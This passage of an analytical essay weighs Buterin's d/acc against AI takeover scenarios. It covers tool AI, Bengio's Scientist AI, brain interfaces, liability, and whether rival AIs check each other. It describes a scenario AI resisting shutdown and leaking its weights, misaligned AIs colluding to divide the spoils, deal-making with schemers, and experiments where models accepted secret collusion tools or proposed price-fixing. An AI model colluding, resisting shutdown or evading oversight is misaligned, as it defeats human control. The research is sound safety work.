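In his challenge to Buterin, Kokotajlo asked for a page on defensive technologies and other preparations that people could begin now, a page on the moment when events depart from *AI 2027*, and one to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over, ending around 2035. Buterin could choose that moment and could even have the AIs fail to win their owners' trust. Kokotajlo later asked Davidson for a similar story of about five pages. *AI 2027* had already promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

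Kokotajlo's request for a story is a fair test of Buterin's argument, because a story has to include who builds each defense, when, and with whose AI, details that a list of defenses can leave out. Buterin did not reply in the discussion where Kokotajlo made the request.

In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, one about keeping AI a controllable tool and the other about d/acc. Buterin was among 13 people who gave interviews or feedback for the d/acc scenario, but Foresight warns against treating it as any contributor's official position. Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* says both scenarios run to 2035 and include timelines and tensions, so their format is close to what Kokotajlo wanted.

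Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* starts from a different point, asking what happens if people deliberately spread technological progress among many groups and build in defense from the beginning. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents the two *AI Pathways* scenarios as alternatives to a race toward AGI. Kokotajlo asked how defenders would cope with misaligned AIs that the race had already produced, or would at least keep leaders from trusting them. A world that built its defenses from the start might never face that problem, but this would not show how to solve it. Foresight and the forecasting platform Metaculus published questions about milestones in each scenario, which stay open until 2030. The answers may show whether the world is moving toward either scenario.

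The closest thing to an answer came from Kokotajlo's own organization, the AI Futures Project. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, develops an aligned AI. This time Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, joins forces with DeepCent's misaligned AI, and publishes its own weights. More than a dozen countries begin using it. By late November 2027, the two misaligned AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over and expect the aligned AI to overtake them soon, so they negotiate. After a treaty that initially shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

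The story supports Buterin's claim that close rivals can change the outcome. But people survive mainly because an aligned AI has more computing power and a government takes its advice. Air filters and secure code hardly appear. The scenario's lead author thinks that, given more time, the misaligned AIs would have won by exploiting whichever fields most favored attack. The story also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo still found its sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic.

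It also contains a warning for d/acc. Agent-4 appeals to governments that do not want to depend on the United States, and because its weights are public, they can run it on their own computers. Their distrust of central power, much like Buterin's, leads them to adopt the attacker's AI.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) went on to recommend a future in which the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project has thus adopted one of Buterin's aims, keeping many groups near the frontier, but in its plan they catch up while governments hold superintelligence back.

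### Resilience without an all-powerful AI

Some researchers support hardening without accepting that a superintelligence would overpower everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) criticizes treating AI like a separate species, but still places it alongside electricity and the internet as a technology that could transform society.

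In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They think many AI executives wrongly expect superintelligence to overcome any slowness in that change, and that some of the industry's strongest critics rely mainly on slowing AI down because they share this belief. Kapoor and colleagues instead want a broad range of defenses that includes alignment but centers on resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

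They base part of their case on a widening gap between AI performance on tasks where a computer can easily check success and on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That is evidence against an immediate intelligence explosion, and so evidence that there is some time to build defenses. It is only weak evidence about whether the defenses would hold against a superintelligence that arrived later.

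Buterin expects AI to help people fit out the world's buildings within a few years, but the slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe would delay defenders too. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want reformers to look for ways to speed up testing. Those trials would delay a company making a vaccine but not an AI secretly making the virus. Institutional delay would slow an AI like the one in *AI 2027* more than it would slow the virus-maker, because that AI needs governments to approve its factories and buy its weapons before it can use either.

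## The reply that AI should stay a tool steered by people

Most of the defenses discussed so far assume that somebody has already built an AI with plans of its own. Buterin also argues that people could instead build AI that extends their own thinking. If people make the plans and AI only helps them think, there is no separate agent to defend against. Such a human-steered tool works step by step at a person's direction and does not pursue long plans of its own. Karnofsky's 2012 example was Google Maps, which works out and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

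People could still use such tools to hurt one another, and a terrorist with a superhuman tool would be far more dangerous than one today. But if this reply works, d/acc would have to defend against people, as it was designed to, rather than against a misaligned superintelligence, the threat it handles worst. Critics of d/acc mostly accept that hardening helps against people.

### From tools to a merger

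Buterin describes three stages in *d/acc*. People begin by building AI as tools instead of highly autonomous agents. They then use virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and brain-computer interfaces to tighten the feedback between person and machine. Eventually the superintelligence is a close combination of machines and people.

His example for the first stage was image software. The best-known AI image generators in 2023 took one instruction and made the image without further input. He preferred programs in which the artist or the AI makes a draft and the two revise it together in real time. He has kept this view while the industry has moved the other way. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes a February 2026 post in which he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. A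 month later, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) called for AI that is a bicycle for the mind and criticized the hope of automating everything as fast as possible.

The second stage would speed up the exchange between a person and the AI. Typing an instruction and reading the result takes at least a few seconds per round, and Buterin thinks a brain-computer interface could cut this to milliseconds with less mental effort. MyToken quotes his wish for a device that shows him a work as the AI generates it, detects how he feels about each part, and adjusts the work in response.

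He admits that the later steps get weird. They include improving the brain through biology and perhaps uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. Uploaded people could protect themselves by keeping backups.

Buterin goes this far because he does not expect the first stage to last. He thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than people, and he concedes that no combination of people using tools with their hands could match it. He also doubts that people could keep giving orders to such a mind from outside. He compares the AI to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper granting the adult freedom.

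He argues that if people give feedback at each step, they have less incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, so it is less likely to act on its own against human values. This is plausible where people delegate mainly because giving feedback is slow and tiring. But a faster interface makes it quicker to consult a person without improving the person's advice. In chess, a human working with a program could once beat the same program playing alone, but programs have improved so much that the human now adds little. If planning goes the same way, companies will have a reason to leave people out even when consulting them takes a millisecond.

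### Designs that leave out the agent

Several researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits of very capable AI without building an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services". These are many separate systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, with limited time and resources, instead of pursuing an open-ended goal. Because AI research also consists of bounded tasks, he argued that AI could speed up its own development without any single system trying to improve itself.

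Drexler argued that even if superintelligent agents appeared later, a world that had first used superintelligent-level services to strengthen its security need not be vulnerable to them. His position is close to d/acc, but he adds that the best AI available to the defenders while they prepare has no plans of its own.

The Open Agency Architecture, which the researcher David Dalrymple outlined in 2022, divides an agent's work among separate components. As Buterin describes it, different components make plans, carry them out and interpret information from the outside world, and a variety of people give feedback in between. Dalrymple also wanted to use a detailed model of the world to check mathematically that a plan stays within agreed limits before it is carried out. The check depends on the model's accuracy, so a plan could pass and still cause harm through something the model leaves out.

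In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that people can safely have a great deal of AI that lacks at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be superhuman without being general or autonomous. He proposes to prevent the combination partly with legal caps on computation, set at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run it.

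Aguirre also contributed to the tool AI scenario in *AI Pathways*. Foresight Institute describes the scenario as a future of powerful but controllable systems with limited agency, and asks whether these systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The answer also affects safety, because the more a society gives up by doing without agents, the more tempting it is for someone to build one.

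### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has developed the most detailed technical proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with coauthors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One of its uses would be to help people build still smarter AI more safely. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work with Bengio, say agency rests on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly, a system's means of acting on the world). They want to pursue intelligence and limit the other two. Bengio's nonprofit for this work, LawZero, started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

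*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a system might work. Software first relabels the training data, so that an article's statement that a drug is safe becomes a record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as established facts. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text and may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. The Scientist AI instead has to explain why the author made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

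The system then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would give after updating its starting beliefs on all the data. Training never rewards the system for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no incentive to steer them. Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the system to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if releasing it adds too much risk compared with giving no answer.

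The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still cause a specified harm with more than a set probability after this check:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

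Those numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a major harm would take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of one plot to be safe, and few predictors would happen to make exactly those errors. They argue that C is small because training does not reward the errors. Both arguments are reasonable, but the design's safety depends on them much more than on the simple inequality.

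The theorem also leaves out much of what the d/acc debate is about. It does not cover people who misuse honest predictions, interactions among several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner could foresee from the data, so an attack based on undiscovered science might get through. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. They give requirements for the relabeling software but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) still described the experiments that would test the theory's assumptions as proposals, and said that LawZero was now researching agentic extensions.

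An honest predictor, if it works, would help answer Demski's question of who invents the defenses when the best AIs are untrustworthy. Defenders could ask it whether another AI's design for an air filter is likely to have a hidden weakness. LawZero also hopes to use it to review what other companies' agents do and block harmful actions, though this would only restrain agents whose owners installed it.

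### Why tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. First, an agent that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than a tool that has to wait for its user. Second, agency makes an AI better at thinking. A system that chooses which data to study, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try can learn more from the same resources than one that only takes in what people give it. So even a developer who only wants good predictions has a reason to build an agent.

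Scientist AI is partly meant to get around the second reason. One component proposes lines of reasoning for the predictor to judge, and any searching or use of other software happens in separate code that people can inspect. Whether this design can match agents that learn by trial and error is an open question.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of the economic cost. If a share h of a project has to go at human speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole project goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. With a tenth of the work at human speed and AI doing the rest a thousand times faster, the project speeds up about tenfold, while a rival that leaves people out entirely speeds up a thousandfold. The AI company Anthropic already has a mild form of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's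 AI, Claude, produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

By late 2026, the industry had moved a long way toward agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows that until June the company's research staff worked more hours than their AI agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November, put October's figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

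Other users are delegating long jobs too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, in a sample of people who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 25.6% had given it at least one job that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. People who aren't programmers also use Codex. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now gets more than 85% of their AI output from it.

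Most of these agents still work toward goals that people set. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people worked interactively with Claude Code, its coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

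So people still steer, but less often and less closely. Anthropic's study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which the company calls a substantial share of use. The Rundown AI cites another Anthropic measure, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' judgment, but in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. This evidence supports Gwern's economic argument, but the figures come from companies that sell agents, and they mostly measure activity rather than the value of the results.

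People can also hand over part of the planning without using an agent. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. They asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after only about a third of requests. When settling on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves. The feedback at each step that Buterin describes is a safeguard only if people use it to disagree.

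### Defectors and brain implants

A world of tools would still have to deal with anyone who builds an agent, and one such person is enough to defeat the plan if nobody can stop the agent. A tool may be easy to turn into an agent, since a simple program can carry out the tool's recommendation, report what happened and ask what to do next. Buterin thinks that finding and stopping every small group that might try this would take a powerful world government, which he does not want. Aguirre's caps would hold back large projects, but they may go out of date. In *d/acc*, Buterin criticized a Californian bill for relying on training cost, and noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for only about $6 million. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run a model covers part of this gap. Without effective enforcement, people with tools would still need defenses that work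 against an agent.

Buterin hopes that a closer link between brains and machines will keep people competitive with AI, but the interfaces will probably arrive after powerful AI. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University tested a system that used electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly. It turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute and, with a large vocabulary, got about a quarter of the words wrong. This was a major advance for patients, but healthy people talk more than twice as fast without surgery. New implants also need years of clinical trials, while a company can update an AI overnight. AI could speed up the research, but then the powerful AI would exist before the interface.

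A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people process information at only about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. Even with a link that responds in milliseconds, the AI would still have to wait for the person to decide. Enhancing or uploading the brain might remove this limit, but both are even further away.

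A brain link would also give attackers a new target. Buterin acknowledges that the devices would read from and write to people's minds, so he wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the code. But an interface could be dangerous even if it worked as designed. Dai worried that an AI learns manipulation easily because it can measure its success. A device that senses how its user feels about each part of a work, as Buterin wished for, would give the AI that measurement almost instantly. If the AI could use it to shape what the user wants, the user's approval would be a poor check on the AI.

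### Making users pay for harm

Buterin would encourage people to choose tools mainly through legal liability. In *d/acc*, he argues for holding users responsible for the harm their AI does, because they decide how to use it. Users who might have to pay for an agent's mistakes would prefer what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that human pilots control in science fiction. He also thinks this rule would put less pressure on companies to close their code or watch their customers than rules aimed at developers would.

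The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer could pay substantial damages, so developers would still want to sell products that don't get customers sued. But he accepts part of the objection, and would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give laboratories and data centers a financial reason to secure their systems.

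Aguirre aims his version of liability more directly at agents. Developers of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and a victim could demand the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Makers of more limited tools would face lighter rules. Buterin's user liability would give tools an advantage only if users believed that agents were more likely to get them sued.

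Both versions have trouble with the largest harms because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion, because it can lose at most what it is worth. After a takeover, there would be no courts. Buterin also notes that liability does not reach militaries. Liability would work best on earlier and smaller failures, where it could make careless agents expensive while courts still function.

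### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test part of Gwern's argument by giving the same long projects to AI agents working alone and to people steering equally capable AI, then comparing the cost, the quality and the number of harmful actions. Companies will want to keep people involved if they still improve the results as AI gets better. If their contribution shrinks toward nothing, as it did in chess, only laws or strong customs will keep them involved. OpenAI's figures measure how often people stepped in, but not how much this improved the work.

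To support the case for Scientist AI, LawZero would have to train a predictor nearly as capable as the best agents without rewarding it for outcomes. It could also train many small predictors from different random starting points and count how many mislead the safety check in a coordinated way. This could show that dangerous predictors are much more common than the theory assumes, though no feasible number of predictors would be enough to confirm a risk as low as one in a million. The case for brain-computer interfaces needs evidence that people who use them catch more of an AI's deceptions than people who use a screen.

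None of these results would show what happens when somebody else builds an agent. A security exercise could give some indication. An autonomous AI would attack a network, and an equally capable AI would defend it but need a person's approval for each step. Researchers could repeat the exercise as both AIs improve. If the defenders do worse each time, tools might still delay the arrival of dangerous agents, but people could not rely on them for protection once those agents arrive.

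## The reply that many rival AIs can hold one another in check

Another reply to the critics is that people will build agents, but that many agents can restrain one another. If no AI is far stronger than the rest and one turns hostile, the others can notice what it is doing, warn people and fight back. Countries have often combined in this way to keep an aggressive neighbor in check.

Buterin was skeptical of this idea in 2023, when he discussed it under the name "polytheistic AI". He understood its appeal. In nine online polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. But his work on Ethereum made him doubt that a balance would last. Several teams write software to run the network, and the community tries to keep any one team's program from dominating. The share of the most popular program,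 Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort. He expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable. The strongest might improve itself quickly enough to pull far ahead, and once AIs were more powerful than people, nobody could restore the balance.

By 2025, in the essay that Kokotajlo reposted, Buterin called the spread of AI technology important for maintaining a balance of power. The two positions are compatible, since a balance can be both necessary and unstable. But someone has to keep restoring an unstable balance. People could do this with Prysm by switching to other programs, whereas a dominant AI might resist being replaced.

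### Why one AI might not pull away

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a world of many AIs is more likely than a "singleton", a single AI that controls everything. In his essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that to become a singleton, the first superintelligence would have to turn a temporary lead into a decisive advantage before its rivals caught up. Whether it could do so depends largely on how long the lead lasts compared with the time AI takes to double in capability during an intelligence explosion.

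If every project doubles its capability every T months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the next project. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

Millidge expects the slower kind of growth. Today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments per second, and companies take three to six months to train a successor. Early theorists had imagined an AI that thought at the speed of a computer chip and doubled its abilities within hours or even seconds. Developers also seem to need to double their resources for each equal step of improvement, and new chips and power supplies take months or years to obtain. He acknowledges that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, which could be much faster.

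The leader would also need a way to use its advantage. Millidge thinks the most obvious way is to hack rival companies and sabotage their AI. He thinks cyber defense is generally stronger than offense, but he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. A biological weapon might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning political power or buying up the world's computers would probably take too long if rivals were only months behind, and he says today's companies seem to be about level.

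A small lead could still grow if the leader used its extra resources to gain more resources. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which the biggest empire tends to keep growing until nobody can stop it. This strategy works against computer-controlled players, but human players see the danger and ally against the leader. A leader 1.4 times as strong as each of four rivals would be much weaker than the four together.

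Millidge sees two advantages for people in such a world. First, if the first powerful AI turned out misaligned, developers could learn from it and do better with the next, because it would not have taken control of everything. Second, like Kokotajlo, he thinks the world could tolerate some misaligned AIs, provided that enough of the others are aligned and attack is not much easier than defense. A balance of power therefore depends partly on hardening, because the number of good AIs would not matter if one rogue AI could kill everyone with a single virus.

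Millidge also points out that safeguards that keep a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals would also keep an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones. And if a singleton would probably be bad, companies that cannot win the race still do some good by competing, because they shorten the time the leader has to become one. Buterin would presumably disagree, since he wants AI to spread but does not want to speed up the most advanced systems.

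Millidge calls his argument highly speculative and the evidence for it weak. The argument also mostly concerns the AIs' relative strength. A balance of power can protect people only if the AIs are comparable in strength, at least one of them is aligned, and the misaligned ones don't join forces.

### Different companies, similar failures

Demski doubted that more companies would bring much variety. He wrote that even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and that one AI's output has already leaked into another's training data and made the second behave like the first. If the usual methods produce a misaligned AI at one company, they may do so at every company.

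Software engineers have tested a similar hope for decades with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. This works well if the programs fail on different inputs. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

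*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the original program, which makes launch decisions for an imaginary missile defense system. Combining versions improved reliability on average, but the failures came from a few kinds of bug that kept reappearing in supposedly different programs.

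In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a majority vote among five models' programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Suppose, for example, that each program fails on 5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.1% of inputs, but with half of that improvement it would be wrong on about 2.6%.

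Models from different companies also make similar mistakes outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Two likely reasons are that the models share training data and that companies train them on similar human ratings. But these figures exaggerate the similarity, because a surprising event makes almost any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

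*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They often do, and more accurate models make more similar errors. This weakens the case for relying on the strongest AIs to watch one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself.

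This evidence shows that a government can't rely on buying from several companies, as Finnveden suggested for military units, to get independent AIs. It would have to test how often the AIs fail together in the situations it cares about. AIs that fail together don't necessarily share goals, though. The same flaw in training could make two AIs each want power for itself, and they would then be rivals.

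### Would misaligned AIs join forces?

Finnveden thought his own suggestion had a deeper problem. If all the AIs were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Millidge expects rival AIs to keep one another in check for a long time, but even he mentions in a footnote that they might end the stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to the power each already has on Earth.

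Davidson asked why the AIs would make a deal with one another instead of with a group of people. If one AI sided with people, it could expose all the others, and people could openly invite it to do so. A commenter called GideonF gave the example of three misaligned AIs. One of them might get a third of the universe by joining the other two, but it might do better by using people's resources to defeat them in return for 80%.

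Finnveden favored offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought the AIs would probably find a way to communicate with one another. He also thought people were unlikely to make a believable offer of a large share of all future resources, and that anyone whose plan relied on such an offer should say so clearly, because giving up that much would be a serious loss in itself. Eventually, the AIs would be so capable that people could not judge which of them was telling the truth about the others.

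Davidson answered that AIs could communicate with people at least as easily as with one another. He also thought people had an advantage in making promises, because they can use courts and contracts that they intend to keep. AIs planning a takeover intend to lie and break the law, so each has reason to distrust the rest. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for similar reasons. Finnveden replied that instead of relying on promises, the AIs would try to make sure each still had bargaining power after the takeover.

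Both doubted that people would take the opportunity. Finnveden put the chance that people would offer enough at less than 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that people might not be, but he noted that only a few people would have to agree to pay. Finnveden thought a few people could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's support, though a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI that did not want much.

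They also disagreed about whether people could check an accusation. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Finnveden expected it to stop working, because an AI may know things the judge cannot check, or hide a flaw in a complicated argument. Davidson thought some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy its weights out of the company. The conspirators could use only plans too complicated for a defector to explain, but that would leave them with fewer options.

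Ruthenis rejected deals with a superintelligence altogether. He argued that people could neither verify nor enforce its promises, so it would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. This is a strong objection to GideonF's example, because an AI that had just defeated its only rivals would have little reason to leave people their 20%. The objection is weaker if the AI has to act first. People don't have to trust its promises if it hands over evidence they can check before they reward it.

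Competition authorities already use this approach against companies that secretly fix prices. The first company to confess often avoids punishment, so every member of the cartel must worry that another will confess first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting such methods to AI. It also notes that collusion can be stable when the same parties deal with one another repeatedly, since anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. A takeover happens only once, so the fear of losing those benefits would do less to keep the AIs loyal to one another in the final step.

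### When an AI would prefer a deal with people

To see what such an offer would have to look like, suppose three equally powerful misaligned AIs are considering a takeover, and one of them could report the other two. It thinks a joint attempt has a 60% chance of success and that, if it succeeds, there is an 80% chance the others let it keep its third of the world's future resources. If it reports the other two, it expects people to stop them with 90% probability. If they are stopped, people give it a share h of future resources with probability c, which represents how much it trusts people. If either plan fails, it gets nothing.

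Value of joining the takeover = 0.6 × 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.16

Value of reporting it = 0.9 × c × h

These formulas apply to an AI that values each extra unit of resources equally. Another AI might gain nothing from having more than a modest amount. The size of the share then makes no difference, so joining is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and reporting is worth 0.9 × c.

| What the AI wants | If it thinks people are 50% likely to pay | If it thinks people are 90% likely to pay |
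|---|---|---|
| As many resources as possible | Reports if offered more than about 36% of the future | Reports if offered more than about 20% of the future |
| A modest amount | Joins the takeover, however large the offer | Reports in return for a modest payment |

So people would have to give up a great deal to win over an AI with unlimited wants, while an AI with modest wants mainly has to believe that people will keep their promise. Both kinds become harder to win over as they grow stronger. If the takeover were 95% likely to succeed and the other AIs were 90% likely to keep their agreement, the AI with modest wants would join them even if it thought people were 90% likely to keep their promise.

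Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on deals with weaker AIs. Schemers are misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers, and Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use them safely. An AI that could take over by itself might demand a large part of the future, plus extra for the risk that people would break the deal. An earlier AI with little chance of taking over has fewer alternatives to a deal, and could help people stop the more dangerous AIs that come later.

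The payments might be tiny if developers could make AIs risk-averse, so they preferred a small, safe reward to a gamble on an enormous one. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organization Forethought, suggests that about 10 cents a day could be enough, though it gives practical and moral reasons for paying more. An AI can easily believe a promise to pay so little, and people can build a record of paying.

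Still, the AI may be unable to tell a real offer from a test, because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, people control much of what an AI can know. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let companies make offers that their AIs can trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over those that rely on promises about the distant future. The usual practice of deceiving AIs in safety tests could make it harder for them to trust any of these offers.

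The example also treats the chance of a successful takeover as fixed, but that chance depends on whether all the plotters stay silent. If each of an AI's two partners has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plot, both stay silent with 81% probability. With nine partners, the probability is only 39%. More AIs would make a conspiracy more fragile, but only if they decided independently, and copies of the same model might all make the same choice. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests changing the training data and its order from one generation to the next, so that misaligned AIs from different generations would be less likely to share goals.

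### Experiments on whether AIs cooperate or report one another

Researchers cannot yet test superintelligences, but they have tested whether current models will secretly work together. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had AI models play two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other the players harvested apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered a player a private message channel or secret strategic advice and told it that this would be unfair to the others. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse.

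Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging the offer was unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, which could protect the other players. When offered the secret advice, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude as their partner, so only 3% and 5% of their attempts, respectively, led to an alliance.

But Claude's refusal depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice 49% of the time. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%. Developers could raise such concerns to discourage collusion, but AIs planning a takeover would be very unlikely to raise them with one another.

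Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play the games with the tools. In the card game, a player can challenge a claim it suspects is a bluff. Players with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% for players without one. In most of their private messages, they promised not to challenge each other, and their average score roughly tripled. A balance of power relies on rivals checking each other, and these players had mostly stopped doing so.

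The models were supposed to beat the other players in these games, so accepting an advantage is much less serious than plotting against humanity. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice only 14% of the time instead of always, though the behavior of the eight models with public weights did not change.

In another case, the model came up with the collusion itself. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending-machine business. The model later wrote that its price coordination had worked.

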